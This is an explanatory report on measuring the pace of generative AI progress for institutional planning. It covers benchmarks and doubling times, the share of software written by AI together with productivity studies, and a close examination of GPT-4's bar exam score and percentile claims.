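# How fast generative AI is improving, and how institutions can plan for it

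## What does it mean to say that AI is improving quickly?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. New versions of these systems come out every few weeks, and many do better than earlier ones on the tests researchers use to compare them. An institution that plans or buys over a year or more therefore has to choose a system whose abilities will probably change before its staff use it. The claim that AI is improving quickly helps with that choice only if it specifies what has improved and on what scale.

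### Models, releases, agents and benchmarks

A generative AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code or images on request. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until its output follows the patterns in the data closely enough to be useful. These numbers normally stay fixed after training, so the model does not improve with use. An office that wants a better model generally waits for a release, which is a new version the developer offers to users.

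AI companies release new models often. Between 21 September and 6 October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, wrote about nine models from six companies. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. Some releases raise test scores, while others mainly cut the price or the waiting time. Product names are a poor guide to these differences. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

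An agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. On its page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR describes building agents by combining a model with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages its exchanges with them. A plain model can write a spreadsheet formula, but an agent can also open the spreadsheet, test the formula and try another if it gets an error.

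A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks are exams designed for people, such as the American bar exam for lawyers. Others consist of software bugs to fix or calculations with known answers. Several organisations also combine scores from many benchmarks into a single number, called an index.

### How a model gets better

According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes recent progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. The report is a review of the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. Better algorithms get more out of each operation.

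Part of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The method works best on problems that a computer can check, so it suits programming and mathematics better than choosing a research topic. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, which lie mostly in those two fields. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. Faster progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving as quickly at the work of an office that mostly writes letters and settles disputes.

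A model can also do better without new training. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user or supplier can often set how long this reasoning runs. Testers therefore give the setting with the score. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results for Claude Opus 5 "set to max reasoning". Longer reasoning usually costs more, so two offices with the same model may get different results because one pays for less reasoning.

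The software around a model, called a scaffold, also affects how well it performs. Before METR's testers measure a model, they try it on a small set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. A scaffold can also set many copies of a model to work at once. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running on Fable 5.2, that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check step by step. The job took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the way the agents worked together.

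### Capability, adoption and the value of the work

Capability is what a model can do when used well. Adoption is how many people or organisations use a model, and for how much of their work. The value of the work is what the institution gains from it, after paying for the model and for the hours staff spend checking its output. People often confuse the three, but a hypothetical office shows how one can change without the others.

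Ten clerks in a town hall answer letters about parking permits. Two of them use a model for first drafts, which they correct before passing them on. One manager signs every reply and gets through 20 a day. The office has its own benchmark of 100 old letters with known right answers, and the model drafts a usable reply to 60 of them.

In spring the supplier releases a new version of the model, and the score on the old letters rises to 80. Capability has gone up, but the same two clerks use the model and the office still sends 20 replies a day, because the manager signs no faster than before. In summer the other eight clerks get accounts. Adoption is now five times as high, but the model is the same and the office still sends 20 replies a day. In autumn the manager lets clerks sign routine replies themselves, and the daily number rises to 35, although neither the model nor its users have changed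 since summer. The model's drafts may well have made 35 possible, but without the new rule they would have kept piling up in the manager's tray.

Most public claims about AI progress concern only one of the three. Anthropic's statement that AI writes over 90% of the company's code, which Forlini repeats, is about adoption. Passing the bar exam is evidence of capability, and so is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR expects the model to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

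METR itself warns against using that measure to judge AI's value. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people new to a project, who are slower than colleagues who know it well. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program cannot score. Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter pieces of real work than projections from such tests imply.

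### Steady growth and doubling time

Steady growth here means growth by the same proportion in each equal period, and the doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this task length doubles every four months. It reaches 2 hours after four months, 4 hours after eight and 8 hours after a year. If it grew by one hour every four months instead, it would reach only 4 hours after a year. Both patterns give 2 hours at four months, so nobody could tell them apart at that point.

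The number of doublings over a period is its length divided by the doubling time, so projected growth depends heavily on the doubling time used. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*, reports that Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said model capabilities double roughly every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the length of task in METR's original chart. Over an 18-month purchase, a seven-month doubling time means growth of about sixfold and a four-month doubling time means about 23-fold, though growth may not continue at either rate.

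Chaudhry's wording also raises a difficulty about measurement. The length of a task can double because hours have a true zero and equal units, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capability has neither. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Lewis adds that if capability rose in proportion to METR's task lengths, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Benchmarks are fairly good evidence of which model is better, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is.

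### Why scores near 0% and 100% hide change

Percentage scores also distort progress because they stop at 0 and 100. A model can improve a great deal and still get almost nothing right on a test that is far too hard, or gain very few marks on one that is far too easy. Epoch AI's index allows for this with an S-shaped curve that links scores to ability, and Lewis gives a worked example with small numbers. The table extends that example, placing a model that scores 50% in the middle and counting ability in equal steps from there.

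| Ability, in steps from the middle | Score | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −3 | 5% | 3 points |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| +1 | 73% | 23 points |
| +2 | 88% | 15 points |
| +3 | 95% | 7 points |
| +4 | 98% | 3 points |

One step of ability adds 23 points in the middle of the scale but only 3 at either end. Even when ability rises steadily, scores therefore barely change at first, then rise quickly, then barely change again. On a test of 100 questions, luck or a few faulty answer keys could also explain a gain of 3 points, but could hardly explain a gain of 23.

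The curve is a convention, and Lewis notes that others fit the data just as well. Equal steps on it also don't necessarily matter equally to a user. The small step from 95% to 98% accuracy cuts errors from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100, which more than halves the corrections for whoever checks the output. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be what counts.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This has become a common problem. Stanford HAI's survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), concludes that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

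When testers make their tests harder, scores drop even though no model has become worse. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when *Claude Debuts Another Opus* appeared. It scores 50 on version 4.3 of the index, for which Artificial Analysis upgraded one test and added another. Buyers can therefore learn little from an index score quoted by a supplier unless they know the version.

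### Frontier models in December 2026, and the buyer's problem

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. In December 2026, the publicly available frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index and found that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Frontier models can carry out long technical projects as agents. Anthropic reports that, before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years.

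The same generation of models does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Strong models are also getting cheaper, which a list of top scores does not show. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, both new, scored within one and three points of Claude Fable 5, respectively, at roughly a third of its cost per task.

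Rankings like these go out of date faster than most institutions can buy. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead that Epoch AI records lasted a little over three months. A specification reflects what models could do and what they cost when it was written, but staff can't start using the system until the budget, tender and security approval are through. By then, the office may be committed to an old model while better and cheaper ones are on sale, or it may have ruled out tasks that have since become feasible. A buyer who assumes rapid progress to allow for this risks paying for gains that never extend to its own kind of work. The federal officials in Bennet's report were already looking for faster and more flexible ways to buy.

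## How much software does AI write?

Better models change an institution's work only if its staff use them. Programming is the best-documented case, because software teams keep a record of every change to their code. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from a quarter to three quarters in 18 months. But companies count that share differently, and a high share is stronger evidence that programmers use AI than that it helps them much.

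Readers need a few programming terms to understand the figures. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as working out a late fee. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project's history. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the team's shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it. If the reviewer approves, the team merges the changes. Code is in production once real users depend on it.

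### Company figures from 2022 to 2026

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's software, published some of the earliest figures. Its assistant Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, suggests the next few lines of code as a programmer types. In February 2023 GitHub announced that Copilot was writing an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% at launch. Those averages cover only Copilot users, and most programmers didn't use Copilot at the time.

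Google's figures start in October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as Fortune (2024) reported. Engineers then reviewed and accepted that code, according to the fuller wording in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. Pichai put the share at over 30% in April 2025, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. A year later, Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) gave 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, again for code that engineers had approved. These are shares of all Google's new code, but Google doesn't say whether it measures code in lines, characters or whole changes.

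Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a rougher estimate on stage in April 2025: software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Those repositories also hold code written long before Copilot, so he probably meant new code.

Anthropic defines its figure more precisely, counting only lines that staff merged to production and that its records can trace to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts these lines at more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. The figure probably understates Claude's part, because the records have gaps and because the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically.

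Anthropic's leaders have also publicly estimated that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* was sceptical of an earlier version of that claim, which matched a forecast by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The "over 90%" that Forlini repeats may therefore reflect a wider count as well as a later date.

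The newest figure covers all GitHub users. Agents opened over 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. This count leaves out AI code in pull requests that people opened, but it includes agents' pull requests that reviewers later corrected or rejected.

Surveys of how much code AI writes rely on programmers' own estimates. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that the 2026 survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, put AI's share at 47%. In a survey by Sonar, which sells software that checks code, 1,149 professionals gave an average estimate of 42% for 2025, including code that AI had "significantly assisted". *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Sonar's results and notes that no one has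 measured the share for the industry as a whole.

### An independent measurement

The best outside evidence is *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in the journal *Science* by Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell AI-written code from human code, rather than relying on what companies or programmers reported. They ran it on more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers had made on GitHub. All the code was in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages.

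In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the classifier on examples of human and AI code. The human examples were largely functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To produce the AI examples, the researchers had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Because the two sets did the same jobs, the classifier had to learn how AI's way of writing code differs from a person's. In tests on functions it had not seen, it rated a random AI function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 96% of the time.

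Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and they can distort the total. The researchers corrected for this with a formula:

estimated AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the proportion of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of human-written functions that it wrongly flags. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%, and the classifier flags 34% of all functions. The estimated share of AI-written functions is then (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%. If the classifier flagged only 10% of functions, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms would explain all the flags. The researchers also excluded small edits by counting a function only when a commit changed more than 80% of its lines.

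AI wrote about 5% of Python functions in the United States in 2022 and 29% at the end of 2024, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. In the earlier version of the study, Daniotti and colleagues found that the American share jumped soon after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The data stop at about the time Claude Code came out, so they miss most of the shift from assistants that suggest lines to agents that write whole changes.

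The researchers also estimated that by the end of 2024, AI had raised programmers' output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%. They compared each programmer's output in quarters with more and less AI use, and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. As a check, the earlier version repeats the calculation for years before the tools existed, when any AI use the classifier detected must have been a false positive. These false positives did not predict output, which suggests that the classifier's errors didn't create the result.

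The 3.6% estimate is uncertain. The earlier version, which used a different sample, put the gain at 2.4% and acknowledges that its design is not the best one for establishing cause. For example, a programmer who starts a big project might use more AI and also make more commits, without the AI causing the extra commits. Open-source Python, which anyone may read and reuse, may also differ from the private code of a bank or a ministry.

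Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers produced significantly more. They also branched out further into kinds of programming that were new to them. This may be because experienced programmers spot bad suggestions more quickly, though the study doesn't establish the reason. An institution that measured success by how much its staff used AI would have rated the less experienced group higher, even though that group had no measurable gain.

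### One week's code, three different shares

Suppose a small team merges ten pull requests totaling 1,000 lines of code in a week. An agent writes a large set of automated tests by itself. Developers build new features and accept some of the lines an AI assistant suggests. They fix several bugs without AI.

| Work merged in the week | Pull requests | Lines | Lines from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes automatic tests | 1 | 700 | 700 |
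| Developers build features with AI suggestions | 4 | 200 | 100 |
| Developers fix bugs alone | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 800 |

The team can truthfully report that AI wrote 80% of its code, because 800 of the 1,000 lines came from AI. It can also report that AI helped with 50% of its pull requests, or that AI produced 10% of them on its own. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines, like the team's 80%, while GitHub's 40% is a share of pull requests started by agents, like the team's 10%. Large automatic changes raise the share of lines but barely affect the share of pull requests.

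The team could get a fourth figure by counting all of the assistant's suggestions, including those that developers reject. If they rejected another 500 lines, AI would have produced 1,300 of that week's 1,500 lines, or 87%, but the rejected lines would never reach a user. Google avoids this problem by counting only code that engineers approve.

"Written by AI" is also a stronger claim than "assisted by AI", but people use the two interchangeably. In a June 2025 podcast interview, Pichai said about 30% of Google's code "uses" AI-generated suggestions, according to a transcript on Amplenote. Meta's figure is looser still. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026, but Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all its engineers commit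 equal amounts, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in only about half of its code.

The share also depends on whose code is counted. Google and Anthropic employ specialists who get their company's newest models early, while the American average of 29% includes people who have never paid for an AI tool. A software supplier's share is likely to fall between the two, and that of a public body's own programmers may be lower still if its security rules block the tools.

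Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also sell the tools they describe, so reporting a high share of AI-written code helps them advertise. They choose which numbers to publish, and outsiders can't inspect most of the code. Still, the figures shouldn't be dismissed for those reasons. Daniotti and colleagues noted that their own estimate for American programmers, about 30%, was close to what Microsoft and Google had claimed. But a high share may not mean that a company's engineers like the tools. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff mocking the AI behind the 75% figure and complaining that it made their jobs harder. The memes don't show how common that view is at Google.

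### Why a share is a poor measure of productivity

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much code a team produces. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week. If AI takes over 800 of them, its share is 80% and the team's output stays the same. If the developers keep writing 1,000 lines and AI adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but the team produces five times as much code. The developers may have time for other work in the first case, while in the second they have five times as much code to review and maintain.

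Anthropic also reports that the total amount of code its typical engineer merged per day was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere, the same article uses a 2021–2025 baseline, which includes the start of the rise.) If that engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, they now merge 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines from other sources, possibly more than the 100 merged in 2024. Most of Claude's code therefore seems to have added to the old volume rather than replaced it.

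Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity over quality. One program can do the same job as another in half the lines, and the shorter one is often easier to maintain. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

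Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. This suggests that the company did not think they were worth four years of an engineer's salary, so valuing them at that amount would overstate the gain.

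*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether more code means more finished software. It uses records from 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison relies on differences in how long firms take to buy the tools. Security checks, legal approval and pilots last longer at some firms than at others, so firms that were growing in similar ways got the tools at different times.

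After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the tasks and projects that teams completed in Jira, a program for tracking work. The number completed rose too little to distinguish from no change, and the results for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers' predictions from their records also suggest that the tasks had not become longer.

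Code review explains much of the gap. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. Agents had sped up the writing, but people still had to check the result. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now uses an automatic reviewer to read proposed changes before staff merge them. Chen and Stratton's averages include firms where few programmers used the agents, and their data end before the newest models were released, so the gain in finished work may now be larger.

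Google has moved away from measuring the share of its code that AI writes. In the 2025 interview, when that share was about 30%, Pichai said the more important number was how much faster AI had made the company's engineering, which he estimated at 10%. In October 2026, he said the share was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

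### What a planner can take from the figures

The figures are strong evidence that a profession can adopt AI very quickly. Companies define the share of code written by AI differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable, but the share has risen steeply at Google, at Anthropic and across GitHub. Researchers who had no tools to sell also found a nearly sixfold rise among American programmers in about two years. A plan that assumes staff will need many years to adopt a useful tool is therefore risky. Programming may be an unusually easy case, however, because computers can check so much of the work.

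The evidence that AI coding tools add value is much weaker. Daniotti and colleagues found a gain of a few percent, and Chen and Stratton could not detect any gain in finished work, although both studied older tools than those now on sale. A buyer whose software supplier announces that AI writes 80% of its code should ask what the supplier counted, and whether this will mean a lower price or earlier delivery. An institution that gives the tools to its own programmers can record how many tasks they finish each month, how long reviews take and how many faults users report. It needs to start recording before the tools arrive so that it has a baseline for comparison.

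## What did passing the bar exam show?

Legal opinions can't be tested by running them, as code can, so law is a useful place to look for progress beyond the work that computers can easily check. The most famous result in law dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The pass has held up well, but the ranking has not, and neither was good evidence that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job.

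### How the exam works

Nearly every American state requires new lawyers to pass a bar exam, and most have adopted the same one, the Uniform Bar Examination. Candidates have typically spent seven years in higher education, including three at law school. About 84% of first-time takers from accredited law schools passed a bar exam in 2025, according to O'Neal's *Bar Exam Results Are In*. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the uniform exam, which has three parts and takes 12 hours over two days.

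| Part | What candidates do | Time | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer 200 questions | 6 hours | 50% | 200 |
| Essays | Answer 6 questions | 3 hours | 30% | 120 |
| Performance test | Complete 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 20% | 80 |

Most multiple-choice questions describe an invented dispute and offer four answers. In one of NCBE's samples, a train has hit a man's car at a crossing, and the candidate must decide whether a neighbour who wasn't there may testify that trains always sound their whistle. In the performance test, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library containing all the law they need, and write something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo.

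Each state sets its own pass mark. NCBE lists marks from 260 to 270 out of 400, so a candidate who scores 265 passes in Minnesota but not in New York.

### From a failing score to 297 points

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a full practice test for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). With the best prompt wording and settings they found, it answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and human test-takers average 68%. A candidate who scored 58% to 62% would be on course to pass in many states, given adequate marks on the other parts.

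GPT-4 got 75.7% three months later, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) reported in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. They used a newer practice exam and averaged all their runs instead of picking the best. GPT-3.5 got 45.1% by the same method, so the gain was about 31 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between the two headline figures.

A fair series starts a little above guessing, with the 34.2% scored by GPT-3 (2020), the first model to beat guessing consistently. Many accounts start instead with GPT-2 at zero, a figure that comes from *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release by Katz's university, Illinois Tech. The paper itself gives GPT-2 no score, because the model could not process the questions consistently.

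Katz and colleagues ran the multiple-choice paper three times for each combination of wording and settings, and a program marked the answers. OpenAI checked that the questions were not in GPT-4's training data. For the written parts, the researchers used the real July 2022 questions. They gave the model one sub-question at a time, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed marks out of six by comparing the output with good answers published by state examiners.

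GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both written parts of the exam, the essays and the practical tasks, where most states treat 4 as a pass. ChatGPT, then running on a version of GPT-3.5, averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks. One task concerned a couple with property in another state. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the local court could annul the marriage but could not divide that property, while ChatGPT described powers the court did not have. GPT-4 made mistakes elsewhere, such as when working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust.

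| Part | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 116 | 157 |
| Essays | 60 | 84 |
| Performance test | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 213 | 297 |

GPT-4's written points are proportional to its marks. It averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, which gives 84 of 120 points. In a real sitting, NCBE scales the written marks to the multiple-choice results, so the same marks might have produced a different total. The multiple-choice score is more reliable because NCBE adjusts that part to make scores comparable between sittings, as The Bar Examiner explains. GPT-4's 157 was well above the July 2026 average of 140.7 reported in TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*.

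### Better than whom?

A percentile is the share of a group that a score beats. A runner who finishes ahead of 90 out of 100 people is at the 90th percentile, but that is a greater achievement in an Olympic trial than in a school race. OpenAI's "top 10%" claim didn't specify the group.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile claim. OpenAI's technical report gave none, and NCBE doesn't publish percentiles. The closest was a footnote in the first draft of Katz and colleagues' paper, which mentioned a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

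Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates makes its score look better, because most of them already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score was about 264 in the February chart and 282 in July's. On the July chart, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, roughly 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez went on to estimate a ranking against first-time takers only. They average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half. Since NCBE scales the written half to match, he assumed an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He also assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and calculated its width from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

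standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In these terms, z is the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average, and it can be calculated from the share of candidates who fail. Martínez's results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. He used OpenAI's figure of 298 for GPT-4's total, one point above Katz's. A score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the average and higher than the scores of 62% of first-time takers.

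Lawyers are people who passed, so he then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 31 people who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, out of 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches his figure for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
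|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. Compared with people who went on to become lawyers, GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on writing. Even these rankings may overstate how well GPT-4 did, since candidates gain nothing by scoring above the pass mark. Martínez compared this to a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if they could (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*).

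### The dispute over the essays

Martínez also doubted the essay marks. State examiners use a detailed marking guide for each question, but Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with published good answers whose own marks are unknown. The two markers were legal experts with no reported training in marking bar exams. State examiners first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree with one another, and they don't know whose essay they are reading. Katz and colleagues knew which answers came from GPT-4, although they later gave unlabelled samples to other lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher.

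Small errors in scoring the written half would change GPT-4's ranking a lot. Martínez calculated that taking nine points off its score would drop it from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers on that half to the 24th.

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Reuters put the criticism to them (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023). They called the figure conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point answers the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group. Their stronger defence is that the paper was mainly about the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. OpenAI, which had put the percentile on its website, declined to comment, according to Tech Brew (2024).

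Martínez's results still support the claim that GPT-4 passed. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. GPT-4's total would fall below 270 only if real examiners cut its written score from 140 points to below 113, which on Katz's conversion means an average mark under 3.4 instead of 4.2. Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be wildly wrong for that to happen. By his estimates, GPT-4 also improved greatly on GPT-3.5, beating 62% of first-time takers compared with 2%.

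His experiments also showed that GPT-4's score depends on the prompt, which matters when comparing suppliers' claims. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and told it what kind of exam it was taking. That difference alone would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time takers on the multiple-choice part.

### Why the pass looked sudden

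A pass mark reduces a long scale of scores to pass or fail, so it can make steady progress look like a single leap. Suppose five successive releases of an imaginary model each score 30 points higher than the one before. The final column uses Martínez's estimates for first-time takers.

| Release | Points | Result at a pass mark of 270 | First-time takers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 210 | Fail | 1% |
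| Second | 240 | Fail | 9% |
| Third | 270 | Pass | 31% |
| Fourth | 300 | Pass | 64% |
| Fifth | 330 | Pass | 89% |

Anyone who looks only at whether each release passed sees no progress, then a breakthrough, then no progress again. Percentiles exaggerate improvement in the middle of the range, much as percentage scores do. Most people's scores lie close to the average, so the same 30-point gain moves a model up 8 percentiles between the first two releases and 33 between the third and fourth.

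GPT-4's actual gain was not this smooth, since it scored 84 points more than ChatGPT. But there were early signs in 2022, when GPT-3.5 failed overall but reached a passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). When Bommarito and Katz asked it to rank the possible answers, the right one was among its first two choices 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They took this to mean that a pass might be near. An institution that waited for a pass before paying attention would have missed that warning. Similarly, an office that plans to act when a model gets 90% of its old cases right should also record the scores below 90%.

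### Exam results since GPT-4

Scores did not rise with every release. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, got 75.0% on a set of NCBE sample questions in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024), no better than GPT-4. By March 2026, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each missing only 13 to 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions, according to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026). At GPT-4's error rate, a model would have missed about 49. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had no incentive to inflate their scores. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and the multiple-choice part is now close to saturation.

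*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reported the first documented perfect score by a model on another legal test, a published version of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Varying the wording of the prompt made no meaningful difference to the leading models' scores, unlike in Martínez's experiments with GPT-4. Preventing the models from reasoning before they answered lowered their scores by up to 8 percentage points.

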